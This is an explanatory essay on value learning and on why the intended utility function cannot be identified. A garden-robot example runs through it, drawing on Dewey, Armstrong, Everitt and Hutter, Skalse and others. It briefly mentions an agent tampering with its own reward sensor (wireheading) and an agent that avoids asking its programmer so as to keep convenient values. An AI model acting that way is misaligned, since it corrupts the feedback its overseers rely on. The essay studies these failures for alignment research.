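# When an agent that learns its goal cannot tell the intended utility function from its rivals

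## Agents that are uncertain about their own goal

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome an agent might bring about, with higher numbers for better outcomes. In the standard theory of rational agents, the designer writes down one such function, and the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. This works well for a chess program, since everyone agrees on what a win is. But nobody knows what function to write for a goal like making people happy, which *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) uses as its example of a hard case.

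A value learner is an agent that maximises expected utility while uncertain which utility function is the intended one. Its designers supply a list of candidate utilities and give each a prior, its probability before any evidence. The intended utility is the candidate that the designers, or the person the agent works for, want it to pursue. The agent revises the probabilities as evidence arrives, and at every stage it acts on the mixture of candidates weighted by their current probabilities.

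Suppose a garden robot chooses each day whether to water the lawn (a), leave the garden alone (b) or replant it (c), and the owner then rates what it did. The designers have thought of three kinds of owner. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Candidate | Prior | Water (a) | Leave alone (b) | Replant (c) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| U1 | 0.45 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1 |
| U2 | 0.45 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1 |
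| U3 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |

Owners of the first two kinds like a watered lawn and mildly dislike neglect, but one kind would love replanting and the other would hate it. The third kind mostly wants the robot to keep off the grass. The robot can rank its jobs before the owner has rated anything, and it waters on the first day because watering has the highest expected utility. Watering has expected utility 0.45 × 0.6 + 0.45 × 0.6 + 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.56, leaving the garden alone has 0.24, and replanting has 0 because its positive and negative terms cancel.

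### How a value learner chooses

The idea in this form comes from *Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011), which argues against using reinforcement learning to build very capable agents. A reinforcement learner's goal is to collect as much reward as it can, but Dewey objects that people want the things the reward was supposed to stand for. He claims that a value learner could instead learn and maximise any initially unknown utility function, so long as its designers give it an idea of what counts as evidence about that function, though this condition is a demanding one.

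The rule for choosing is to take the action x that makes the following sum as large as possible:

Σₕ P(h | e, x) × ( Σᵤ P(u | h) × u(h) )

The letter e stands for everything the agent has done and observed so far, and h for a complete history, which lists each action and the observation that follows it from the start to some final step. P(h | e, x) is the probability that h will occur, given e and that the agent now does x. It expresses the agent's beliefs about the world and doesn't depend on its goals. In an example from *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012), the environment returns the observation 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2 whatever the agent does, so a history with the observations 1, 0, 1 has probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128.

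In the bracket, u(h) is the utility of the history h according to candidate u, and P(u | h) is the probability that u is the intended utility given all the evidence in h. The agent multiplies the two for each candidate and adds the products to get a single score for the history. It then averages these scores over all the histories that might follow from x.

The second probability is P(u | h) rather than P(u | e), so the agent weights each candidate by the belief it would have at the end of that particular history, after evidence that has not yet arrived. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) shows why this matters with an agent that is split evenly between valuing cake and valuing death. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and before acting it may ask its programmer, without penalty, which value is right. Suppose it scores every future by today's even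 split. If it asks, half the time it will bake a cake, which it now values at 0.5, and half the time it will cause three deaths, which it now values at 1.5, for an average of 1. If it does not ask, it will cause the three deaths and score 1.5. It therefore does not ask, even though the answer would tell it which value is right.

Using P(u | h) instead corrects the sum. As the essay *Cake, or death!* shows, the cake is worth 1 in the history where the programmer answers "cake", and the three deaths are worth 3 in the history where the answer is "death". Asking therefore has an average value of 2, which is more than the 1.5. Armstrong remarks that the mistake is obvious in a toy model but easy to make without noticing in a larger one. *Value learners & wireheading*, an essay on Dewey's formalism, gives a similar example in which a drone has to deliver a sandwich but does not know whether the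 customer is at home or at work. Finding out is wasted effort under the drone's present mixture of goals, since both destinations look equally good, but it is the sensible first step under the goal the drone will have once it knows.

A value learner is mathematically an ordinary agent that maximises one fixed utility function, as *Value learners & wireheading* correctly points out, because the bracket depends only on h and so is itself a utility function over histories. One might therefore object that the agent isn't really uncertain about its goal. The formula does change the designer's job, which is now to list candidate utility functions and state how evidence bears on them, instead of scoring every history directly. But because the agent maximises this fixed function, it has no further standard by which to correct a bad rule of evidence. *Cake, or death!* locates "all the subtlety of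 the value learning" in the one term P(u | h), and the formula puts almost no limits on what a designer writes there. Armstrong adds in a footnote that this probability need not reach 0 or 1 even when the agent has collected every relevant fact, so the agent may still not know which candidate it is supposed to maximise.

The formula is better used as a standard for judging designs than as a program to run, because there are so many possible histories. Even over a ten-day season, the garden robot has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible sequences of jobs. Armstrong points out that an agent need not store its candidates one by one if it can estimate their weighted sum some other way. This makes the bracketed sum easier to compute but doesn't reduce the number of histories. Histories that stop short raise another problem. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025)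 considers agents with some hypotheses that predict only the first part of a history. The missing probability can be read as the chance that the agent dies or as total ignorance, and the utility of the unfinished history depends on which reading is used. The problem doesn't arise for the garden robot, because its season has a fixed length.

### Rewards as evidence

Building an agent from the formula requires specifying P(u | h), which Everitt and Hutter do in about the simplest way possible. Their agent takes an action, which puts the world into some state. A principal, meaning the person or program whose utility function is the intended one, observes the state and issues a reward equal to its utility. In their chess example, the principal is a referee who gives 1 when the agent has won, −1 when it has lost and 0 otherwise. The agent doesn't know at first which positions are wins and learns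 this from the rewards. It treats them as evidence about which states are good, whereas a reinforcement learner would treat the same rewards as the thing to maximise.

Turning testimony into belief takes a likelihood, the probability that a given piece of evidence would appear if a given candidate were the intended utility. In Everitt and Hutter's model it is all or nothing. If candidate u assigns the state exactly the reward r that the agent saw, the likelihood is 1, and otherwise it is 0. Bayes' rule then says to multiply each candidate's prior by its likelihood and rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

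P(u | s, r) = P(u) × P(r | s, u) / Σᵥ P(v) × P(r | s, v)

The sum in the denominator runs over all the candidates v. The result is the utility posterior, the agent's probabilities over the candidates after updating on its evidence. With a likelihood of this kind, the update eliminates every candidate that predicted a different reward and scales up the probabilities of the rest without changing their relative odds.

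Everitt and Hutter consider an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. The agent could tamper with its own reward sensor, so they restrict its actions to remove the motive to tamper. The garden robot receives its owner's ratings unaltered, and it uses the posterior from each rating as the prior for the next.

On the first day, then, the robot waters the lawn. Suppose the owner's rating is 0.6. U1 and U2 both predicted this and U3 predicted 0.2, so U3 drops out. The two survivors had prior probabilities adding up to 0.90, and 0.45 / 0.90 leaves each of them at one half. (Had the rating been 0.2, the robot would have been certain of U3 by the first evening.)

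Suppose the robot continues for a thousand more days, watering on some and leaving the garden alone on others. Every watering earns 0.6 and every day of neglect earns 0.2. Each of these ratings has probability 1 under both U1 and U2, so each day the robot multiplies both probabilities by 1 and they stay at one half. The robot learns nothing about the owner from the thousand ratings that it hadn't learned from the first. We write p for the probability of U1 once U3 has been ruled out, so U2 has probability 1 − p. In this case p stays at 0.5.

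The deadlock remains if the all-or-nothing likelihood is replaced with one that allows for mistakes. Suppose the owner makes a mistake on one day in ten, writing 0.2 for 0.6 or the reverse. A first rating of 0.6 for watering then leaves U3 with a probability of about 1.2 per cent instead of zero, and a second reduces it to about 0.14 per cent. U1 and U2 remain equally probable because they assign the same probability to each rating, including mistaken ones.

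The evidence can also be people's behavior or advice rather than ratings. Everitt and Hutter note that the same rule covers inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent infers what people want from what they do. The likelihood is then the probability that a principal with utility u would act as the observed person did. If the agent asks the principal what to do next, the likelihood is the probability that such a principal would give that advice. Many proposals for learning what people want therefore share this form, and differ in what evidence the learner sees and how it assumes each kind of principal would produce that evidence.

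### When candidates predict the same evidence

Learning usually goes much better than this. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, a set of lecture notes, works through the simplest case of success. One of two hypotheses, A and B, is true. Each period brings a signal that points to the true one with probability q, which is more than one half, and to the false one otherwise. Let the prior probability of A be π, and suppose that n of the first t signals have pointed to A. The posterior probability of A is then

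1 / ( 1 + ((1 − π) / π) × ((1 − q) / q)²ⁿ⁻ᵗ )

The exponent 2n − t is the number of signals for A minus the number for B. If q = 0.7 and A is true, we expect fourteen of twenty signals to favour A. The difference is then 8, and a learner that began at even odds is about 99.9 per cent sure of A. A learner that began by giving A a probability of 1 per cent is about 90 per cent sure. In the long run the share of signals for A settles at q, so the difference grows without limit and the posterior probability of A tends to 1. A posterior concentrates when it puts probability approaching 1 on a single candidate, or on a single class of candidates that the evidence cannot distinguish.

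If q is one half, though, the fraction (1 − q) / q and every power of it equal 1, so the posterior stays at π however many signals arrive. Ratings can't separate U1 from U2 either when they are all of watering and neglect. Before stating the general theorem, Liang excludes this case by assuming that no two values of the unknown produce the same distribution of signals.

Economists and statisticians have settled terms for this problem, which Lewbel (2018) surveys in *The Identification Zoo*. The analysis starts from what would be "knowable from unlimited amounts of whatever type of data we have". Two candidate utility functions are observationally equivalent if they give the same probability to all the evidence under consideration. A utility function is identified if enough evidence of the given kind would separate it from every rival. It is partially identified if even unlimited evidence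 of that kind would rule out only some rivals. Lewbel calls the candidates that remain, including the true one, the identified set. If unlimited data cannot separate two candidates, neither a larger sample nor a better estimator will.

All of these terms are relative to a kind of evidence. If the owner rates only a and b, U3 is identified, because the first rating would reveal it if it were the intended utility function. U1 is only partially identified, because those ratings cannot distinguish it from U2. If the owner can also rate c, all three are identified, and a single rating of c is enough, since the candidates predict 1, −1 and 0 for it. Which jobs the owner rates matters more than how many different jobs are rated. Everitt and Hutter found something similar in a related calculation, where they recovered an agent's prior over utility functions from the rewards it expected. They observe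 that several utility functions will often give the same reward in a state, in which case the calculation needs further states. With ten utility functions and seven possible rewards, two states were enough, provided they were well chosen.

A robot that has only partly learned its goal can look as if it has fully learned it. After the first rating, the robot's posterior gives U1 and U2 a combined probability of 1, and the robot perfectly predicts every later rating of a and b. But the relative probabilities of U1 and U2 are the same as in the prior. If the designers had started with 0.72 for U1 and 0.18 for U2, the robot would have ended up with p = 0.8 after the same ratings from the same owner. Someone who saw only the final number could mistake it for a finding about the owner, when it is the designers' initial guess with U3 removed.

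### Evidence that the learner selects

Liang's signals arrive every period regardless of what the learner does. Much of the theory of learning makes a similar assumption, which is reasonable when someone hands the learner its evidence. But a working value learner's ratings depend on the jobs it does. Evidence is agent-selected when its content depends on what the agent chose to do, visit or ask. The closest example in Lewbel's survey is an experimenter who sets the temperature for each run and records the outcome. With enough runs, the experimenter can learn how outcomes depend on temperature, but only at temperatures the experiment can reach, which may not include a million degrees.

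The garden robot could reach the informative setting tomorrow by replanting, but watering has a higher expected utility. At p = 0.5, watering is worth 0.6 for certain, leaving the garden alone is worth 0.2, and replanting is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0. A robot that chooses the best job each day therefore waters. It receives the 0.6 it knew it would receive, so its beliefs stay the same and it faces the same choice the next day. If U1 is the intended utility, the robot will collect 0.6 a day forever when it could have collected 1, and none of its ratings will show that anything is wrong.

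The owner could instead assign the jobs in a repeating rotation of watering, leaving alone and replanting, rather than let the robot choose. The candidates, the prior and the likelihood stay the same. By the third evening the robot has a rating of c and knows which utility function is the intended one. If it is U2, finding this out will have ruined one garden.

A robot that follows the full formula is less short-sighted than one that picks the best job of the day, because the formula adds up whole histories. In some of these, the robot replants once, reads the rating and spends the rest of the season on the right job. The formula scores those histories by the posterior the robot would have after that rating, so what the robot learns raises their score. Whether this is enough to justify replanting depends on how many days are left to use what it learned and on how bad the one bad day would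 be.

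## Utilities that a given kind of evidence can never separate

The garden robot could tell U1 from U2 with one rating of replanting. Other learners cannot identify the intended utility function however much evidence they collect, because everything they can observe fits several utility functions equally well. Researchers have studied this most closely for inverse reinforcement learning, where the evidence is a person's behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the inverse reinforcement learning problem in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* and described all the goals that would make the observed behaviour optimal.

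In this setting the person moves between states and chooses an action in each. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. A reward function R assigns a number to every step, and the utility of a history is the sum of its rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the next step counts relative to the current one. Each candidate reward function therefore defines one candidate utility function.

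### Rewards that explain the same behaviour

Suppose the robot spends a season watching its owner look after the lawn. If she waters it, it is green the next morning, and if she doesn't, it is dry. She waters it every day. Let R(green) be her reward for each morning the lawn is green and R(dry) her reward for each morning it is dry.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate Ng and Russell's condition on the rewards that could explain such behaviour. A policy is optimal for R exactly when, for every action a,

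(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here Pₐ is the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state after action a, P is the same table under the policy, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP)⁻¹R lists the long-run value of starting in each state and following the policy. Multiplying it by P − Pₐ compares the expected value of the next state under the policy with its expected value after a. The condition holds when no single departure from the policy leads to a higher expected value.

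For the lawn, arriving at green and watering from then on is worth R(green) / (1 − γ), while arriving at dry and watering from then on is worth R(dry) + γR(green) / (1 − γ). The difference is R(green) − R(dry), so the condition reduces to R(green) ≥ R(dry). Rewards of 1 and 0 satisfy it, as do 100 and 99, or 5 and 5. If we restrict both rewards to lie between 0 and 1, the pairs that satisfy it fill half of the unit square, and observing a second season of watering doesn't shrink that region.

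The pair 5 and 5 describes an owner who doesn't care about the lawn. A constant reward always satisfies the condition, because every policy is optimal for someone who is indifferent. Amin and Singh point out that further experiments can't rule it out. An indifferent person may act just like someone with strong preferences, so a method guaranteed to recognise indifference would mistake the person with strong preferences for an indifferent one.

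A value learner can do a little better here because it works with likelihoods. If the designers assume that an indifferent owner tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to water, then ten waterings in a row have probability 1/1024 under indifference and 1 under a preference for green. The robot soon almost rules out indifference. But this inference depends on the assumption about how indifferent people behave, and the robot would mistake an indifferent owner who waters out of habit for one who prefers green.

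### Units, zero points and real differences

Amin and Singh divide these ambiguities into two classes. They call two reward functions behaviourally equivalent if they make the same policies optimal in every possible environment, and they prove that adding a constant to R or multiplying it by a positive number gives an equivalent function. Ambiguity between equivalent functions, which differ only in zero point and unit, is representational. Two non-constant functions are equivalent exactly when they match after subtracting each function's smallest reward from all its rewards and dividing by its range. For example, the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) become (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). Amin and Singh also count the constant reward as representational.

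Experimental ambiguity is a real difference in what the person wants that does not show in the environment where the learner watched but would show in some other environment. When we apply the test to the robot's two surviving candidates, U1 becomes (0.5, 0, 1) for watering, leaving alone and replanting, and U2 becomes (1, 0.75, 0). The results differ, so the two candidates describe different preferences and the ambiguity between them is experimental. Amin and Singh show that a learner free to choose the environments can eliminate experimental ambiguity.

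They consider representational ambiguity superficial, which is true for an agent that pursues a single reward function. But a value learner averages over several candidates, and the average depends on their relative scales. On the first day, the robot preferred watering the garden to leaving it alone, with expected utilities of 0.56 and 0.24. If every number in U3 is multiplied by 10, which doesn't change what the third kind of owner would do, watering is worth 0.74 and leaving the garden alone is worth 0.78, so the robot leaves it alone. Adding a constant to U3 wouldn't change the robot's choice, because it raises the expected utility of every job by the same amount. The designers therefore need to put all the candidates on a common scale, but they can't learn which scale to use by observing choices of this kind.

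### Invariance partitions

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) gives a single definition that can be used to compare ratings, behaviour and other kinds of evidence. It treats a source of data as a function f that maps the true reward function to everything that unlimited data from the source would reveal, such as a list of ratings, a policy or a probability distribution over choices. The invariance partition of f puts two reward functions R₁ and R₂ in the same group exactly when f(R₁) = f(R₂). Reward functions in the same group are called observationally equivalent for that source.

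Ratings of watering and leaving alone sort the robot's candidates into {U1, U2} and {U3}, while ratings of replanting give each candidate a group to itself. Skalse and colleagues call one source "no more ambiguous" than another if any two functions it fails to separate are also inseparable by the other. By that definition the replanting ratings beat the others outright. (Applied to plans instead of data, the same construction tests whether an ambiguity affects what the agent should do.)

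Two sources are incomparable if each separates some pair of utility functions that the other can't. Using both then leaves less ambiguity than using either alone. Skalse and colleagues add that most of the common sources are ambiguous in similar ways, as long as the environment stays the same.

### Changing the rewards without changing the behaviour

With infinitely many possible reward functions, nobody can list the groups one member at a time. We can describe them instead by the changes to a reward function that keep it in its group. Positive scaling, multiplying every reward by the same positive number, is the simplest of these. Potential shaping changes the rewards far more. It takes any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, called a potential, and replaces the reward for a step from s to s′ with

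R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose γ = 0.9 in the lawn example. The original reward function gives the owner 1 for each step that ends with a green lawn and 0 for each that ends with a dry one. Let Φ(green) = 0 and Φ(dry) = 5.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Green lawn, water it, stays green | 1 | 1 |
| Green lawn, leave it alone, turns dry | 0 | 0 + 4.5 − 0 = 4.5 |
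| Dry lawn, water it, turns green | 1 | 1 + 0 − 5 = −4 |
| Dry lawn, leave it alone, stays dry | 0 | 0 + 4.5 − 5 = −0.5 |

Someone with the shaped rewards also waters every day, although those rewards seem to describe a person who enjoys watching a green lawn die and hates reviving it. Starting from a green lawn, watering forever is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 under both functions. Letting the lawn dry for one day and watering from then on is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 under the original function and 4.5 + 0.9 × (−4 + 0.9 × 10) = 9 under the shaped one. Starting from a dry lawn, every plan is worth exactly 5 less under the shaped function than under the original.

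This happens because the potentials cancel along any history. Each step adds γΦ(s′) for the state it enters, and the next step subtracts Φ(s′), discounted by one more factor of γ, which is the same amount. This leaves only −Φ of the first state. The owner can't change where she starts, so her ranking of plans stays the same.

The cancellation requires the shaping term to use the same γ that she plans with. Suppose she is about to move house and her discount factor falls to 0.5, while the rewards in the table stay as they are. With the original rewards, keeping a green lawn green is worth 2 and letting it go dry for good is worth 0. With the shaped rewards, keeping it green is still worth 2 but letting it go dry is worth 4, so she stops watering. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove more generally that, for demonstrators whose choices include some randomness, watching the same person under two discount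 factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, resolves ambiguity that no amount of watching in one environment could.

Redistribution over successor states applies when an action has uncertain results. Suppose a faulty hose means that watering leaves the lawn green with probability 0.8 and dry with probability 0.2. An owner who gets 1 for green and 0 for dry expects 0.8 from watering. So does an owner who gets 0.5 for green and 2 for dry, since 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.8. The two owners prefer opposite results, but since neither can choose the result, every plan has the same expected utility for both. Skalse and colleagues note that this ambiguity arises only if the reward may depend on the state the step leads to. Designers can remove it by letting the reward depend only on the state and action, but this rules out owners who care which result occurs.

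### What each kind of evidence leaves open

Skalse and colleagues work out the invariance partitions for a range of sources. In the table below, a trajectory is a whole sequence of states and actions from a starting state, and a fragment is any stretch of a trajectory. A "noisily rational" person usually takes the best action but sometimes takes a worse one, with a probability that falls exponentially as the loss grows.

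| Evidence, in unlimited supply | What it leaves undetermined |
| --- | --- |
| Optimal behaviour in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Noisily rational behaviour in every state | Potential shaping; redistribution over successor states |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectories | Shaping with the same potential at every starting state; rewards for steps nobody can reach |
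| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Rewards for impossible steps |
| Error-free comparisons of trajectories | At least what noisy comparisons of trajectories leave open, and positive scaling |

Optimal behaviour leaves the most utility functions indistinguishable. It shows which action is best in each state but not how much worse the others are, so the agent cannot tell an owner who would be mildly annoyed by a dry lawn from one who would be heartbroken.

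It may seem odd that people who make mistakes are more informative than people who don't. The reason is that, in this model, the frequency of a mistake depends on its cost. If G₁ and G₂ are the total discounted rewards of two trajectories, the person prefers the second with probability

exp(βG₂) / (exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂))

where β measures how reliable she is. With β = 1 she picks the better of two trajectories 73 per cent of the time if it is better by 1, and 88 per cent of the time if it is better by 2. Someone who collects enough of her answers can work backwards from the percentages to the gaps. An error-free judge picks the better one every time in both cases, which gives only the order. If instead she slipped on one day in ten whatever was at stake, her slips would be useless for this purpose. Skalse and colleagues warn that their results for noisy evidence "rely very heavily on the precise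 structure of the decision noise".

The theorems also treat β as known. A person with β = 2 and a utility gap of 1 gives the same answers as one with β = 1 and a gap of 2. In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) note the same equivalence for the corresponding parameter in their own model, which they fix at 1 by convention. So positive scaling is missing from the noisy rows of the table only because the theorems assume the noise level is already known. This matters to a value learner because the relative scale of the candidates can decide what it does, as the robot's first day showed.

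Comparisons of fragments distinguish utilities so well because a fragment can be as short as one step. The robot could ask the owner whether she prefers a day on which a green lawn stays green or one on which it turns dry. The original rewards for these days are 1 and 0, and the shaped rewards are 1 and 4.5, so the answer would distinguish two owners who act identically all season. This works only if she judges the day by itself. If she also counts the trouble a dry lawn will cause her later, her answer compares long-run values and can no longer distinguish the original rewards from the shaped ones.

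### Places the demonstrator never goes

The first two rows of the table are for a robot that learns what the owner would do in every state. In practice, the robot sees her act only in the states she enters. If she starts with a green lawn and waters it every day, the lawn never dries out, so the robot never learns what she would do if it did.

Skalse and colleagues find that the rewards in such states can vary "greatly, but not arbitrarily". If a dry lawn that stays dry earns 1.1 a day instead of the original 0, letting the lawn dry out earns her 0 on the first day and 1.1 a day afterwards, which is worth 0.9 × 11 = 9.9 in total. Watering is still worth 10, so she waters, and the robot sees nothing new. At 1.2 a day the total would be 10.8 and she would stop watering. Her behaviour therefore shows only that the rewards in a state she avoids are too low to make her enter it. If the robot then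 takes over a garden that is already dry, it should water under the original rewards. With 1.1 a day for a dry lawn, it should leave the lawn alone, because that is worth 11 and watering is worth 10.

A noisily rational owner would sometimes forget and let the lawn turn dry, and the robot would see what she did next. Demonstrators of this kind therefore leave fewer utilities indistinguishable. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that adding a term to the reward leaves the distribution of trajectories unchanged exactly when the term is a potential shaping plus something that equals zero, with probability one, on every step the demonstrator takes. The result holds for tasks with a fixed number of steps, including those with continuous states and actions. On steps that have probability zero, the reward can take any value. In a garden with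 finitely many states and actions, those are only the steps that nobody could reach from the starting state, since this demonstrator tries every available action now and then.

That statement assumes unlimited data. With a finite number of demonstrations, a state that the owner enters once in ten thousand days is effectively unvisited. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also find that when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. But their error measure ignores any change in the weights that the behaviour can't reveal, so the fast rate doesn't help with the ambiguities described here.

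### The same limits in econometrics

Economists reached these results earlier, under different names. In dynamic discrete choice, a branch of econometrics, researchers try to recover people's preferences from a record of their decisions over time, such as when to replace a bus engine. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the field's standard model and machine learning's model of a noisily rational demonstrator are the same. Economists attribute the variation in a person's choices to shocks to her preferences that the observer can't see, while machine learning researchers assume that she values some randomness for its own sake. Both assumptions lead to the same choice probabilities, so no record of her choices could show which is right.

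*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) reports that several economists, including Rust in 1994 and Magnac and Thesmar in 2002, showed that choices alone don't determine preferences. Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar with the result that two reward functions on states and actions produce the same choice probabilities if and only if they differ by potential shaping. Counting the unknowns in the lawn example makes this plausible. The lawn has two states and two actions, so there are four unknown rewards, but the owner's behaviour gives only two numbers, her probabilities of watering a green lawn and a dry one. That leaves two numbers undetermined, Φ(green) and Φ(dry).

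If she is noisily rational with β = 1, she waters on 73 per cent of days under either the original or the shaped rewards. A third reward function, the logarithm of her own choice probabilities, fits just as well. It assigns log 0.73 = −0.31 to watering and log 0.27 = −1.31 to leaving the lawn alone. Van der Laan and colleagues make good use of this function, because it gives the right differences in value between policies in the same environment. But it explains nothing about what she wants, because it only restates her behaviour.

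Economists usually handle this by assuming that the reward of one "anchor" action is already known in every state. Suppose leaving the lawn alone always earns 0. The long-run value V is then the same in both states and satisfies V = 0.9V + 1.31, where 1.31 is minus the logarithm of her probability of leaving the lawn alone. This gives V = 13.1, which implies that watering earns 1.

Kang calls the anchor "a *normalization*, not a restriction", while Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Kang is right about behaviour in the observed environment, where every choice of anchor values fits equally well. But suppose the owner's true rewards are the shaped ones. The anchored estimate is still 1 for watering and 0 for leaving alone, and it still correctly predicts that she waters on 73 per cent of days. If her discount factor falls to 0.5, the estimate still predicts 73 per cent, but she now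 waters on only 27 per cent of days. A value learner has to act in situations where it has not watched anyone, so its designers should heed Rawat and Rust's warning.

### When the decision process is unknown too

Everything so far assumes that the learner knows how the person's preferences lead to her behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the relationship between human preferences and behaviour is very complex, so any simple model of it will be partly wrong. The learner could try to infer this relationship from the same observations it uses to infer the preferences.

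Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that a person's reward function can't be inferred from their policy without further assumptions. They describe a person by a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner, a function that takes any reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the person's competence, biases and mistakes. A pair is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π. They prove that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p that makes (p, R) compatible with π. The proof chooses p to be the planner that returns π whatever the reward function is.

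The theorem assumes that the learner already knows the policy perfectly, so more observation would not help. The new environments that resolve experimental ambiguity would not help in general either, because some planner will fit whatever the person does there too.

Suppose the owner waters the lawn every day except Sunday. The table lists five pairs that fit this behaviour exactly and shows what a robot would do if it adopted each pair's reward function.

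| How she decides | What she wants | What the robot would do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plans sensibly but forgets on Sundays | A green lawn | Water every day |
| Follows a fixed routine whatever she wants | Nothing | Anything at all |
| Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | To do exactly what she does each day | Copy her, Sundays included |
| Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | To do anything except what she does | Water on Sundays only |
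| Plans sensibly for the opposite of what she wants, but forgets on Sundays | A lawn that is not green | Never water |

Most people would pick the first row without hesitation. Armstrong and Mindermann call the next three degenerate. The last row is the sensible pair from the first row with both the planner and the reward function reversed.

Their paper also gives a lower bound on how much utility the agent could lose. A policy's regret under a given reward function is the utility it loses compared with the best policy available. They use a theorem from work on corrupted reward signals, which shows that any policy the agent might adopt has, under some reward function, at least half of the worst regret possible. An agent that knows nothing about the planner can't rule that reward function out.

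A preference for simple explanations would not lead a learner to reject the odd pairs, even though they look contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it. Running a compatible pair's planner on its reward function produces the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. The degenerate pairs need little more than the policy, which puts them among the simplest. One of them adds the instruction "take the action with the highest reward", which is a few lines of code. Reversing both halves of a pair also takes only a short instruction, so the sensible pair and its opposite have nearly the same length.

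These results depend on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the sensible pair has the shortest program, and the proofs exclude this by assuming a language that expresses the basic operations briefly. Even pairs whose programs are nearly the same length can differ greatly in probability. Under a prior that halves the probability for each extra bit, a ten-bit difference makes one pair about a thousand times more probable than the other. But nothing in the argument shows that the difference would favour the sensible pair.

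Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones, and they support this with evidence about people. To describe human bias properly, a planner would have to specify, for instance, why irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a bias, between cultures and sometimes with themselves, so the observed policy alone can't settle those details. The conjecture is plausible, but even without it, relying on simplicity is a mistake because simplicity fails to separate what the owner wants from its exact opposite.

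For a value learner, the problem is in the likelihood, which is the probability of a policy given a reward function. It is an average over planners, P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) × P(p), and the robot can't compute it until someone supplies P(p). Suppose the robot starts out thinking the owner is equally likely to prefer a green lawn or a dry one, and its designers assume a 0.95 probability that she acts on her preferences and 0.05 that she acts against them. When she waters the lawn, the robot's probability that she prefers green rises from 0.5 to 0.95, and it stays there however long she keeps watering. That figure comes from the designers' assumption about her rationality. Asking her doesn't solve this, because her answer is also behaviour. The ratings in the original example were informative only because the likelihood assumed an honest owner.

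All the replies that Armstrong and Mindermann discuss add an assumption about how people think. The most common is noisy rationality, which they consider too strong because people err systematically. A robot that assumed it would conclude from a season of missed Sunday waterings that the owner likes her lawn dry on Sundays. Other researchers have modelled particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and inferred them together with people's preferences. This helps with the biases they model. A more ambitious approach treats apparent mistakes as the best that a mind with limited computing power could have done in the environment where it evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this would be extremely difficult to carry out, and that it assumes people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they are not.

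Their own proposal starts from the fact that people constantly judge each other's wants and mistakes, and often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a small set of them, together with enough data, will be sufficient. In the lawn example, one such assumption, that people seldom work steadily against their own wishes, excludes the last row of the table. The robot must still decide whether the owner forgets on Sundays or prefers it that way.

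## Checking whether the surviving utilities disagree about the plan

A robot can be unsure which utility function is the intended one and still know what to do. If the ground is frozen and nobody can replant, watering is the garden robot's best job under both U1 and U2, so it loses nothing by not knowing which kind of owner it has. Once the ground thaws, the best job differs between U1 and U2, and the robot could ruin the garden by choosing the wrong one. Designers can tell these situations apart by computing the regret of each job under each candidate.

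### The regret test

In symbols, the regret of an action x under a candidate u is

regret(x, u) = maxₓ′ u(x′) − u(x)

The test computes the regret of the planned action under each candidate that still has positive probability. It then adds up the probabilities of the candidates under which the regret exceeds a chosen tolerance, the largest acceptable loss. The total is the posterior probability that the plan loses too much.

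| Job | Regret if U1 is intended | Regret if U2 is intended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Water (a) | 0.4 | 0 |
| Leave alone (b) | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Replant (c) | 0 | 1.6 |

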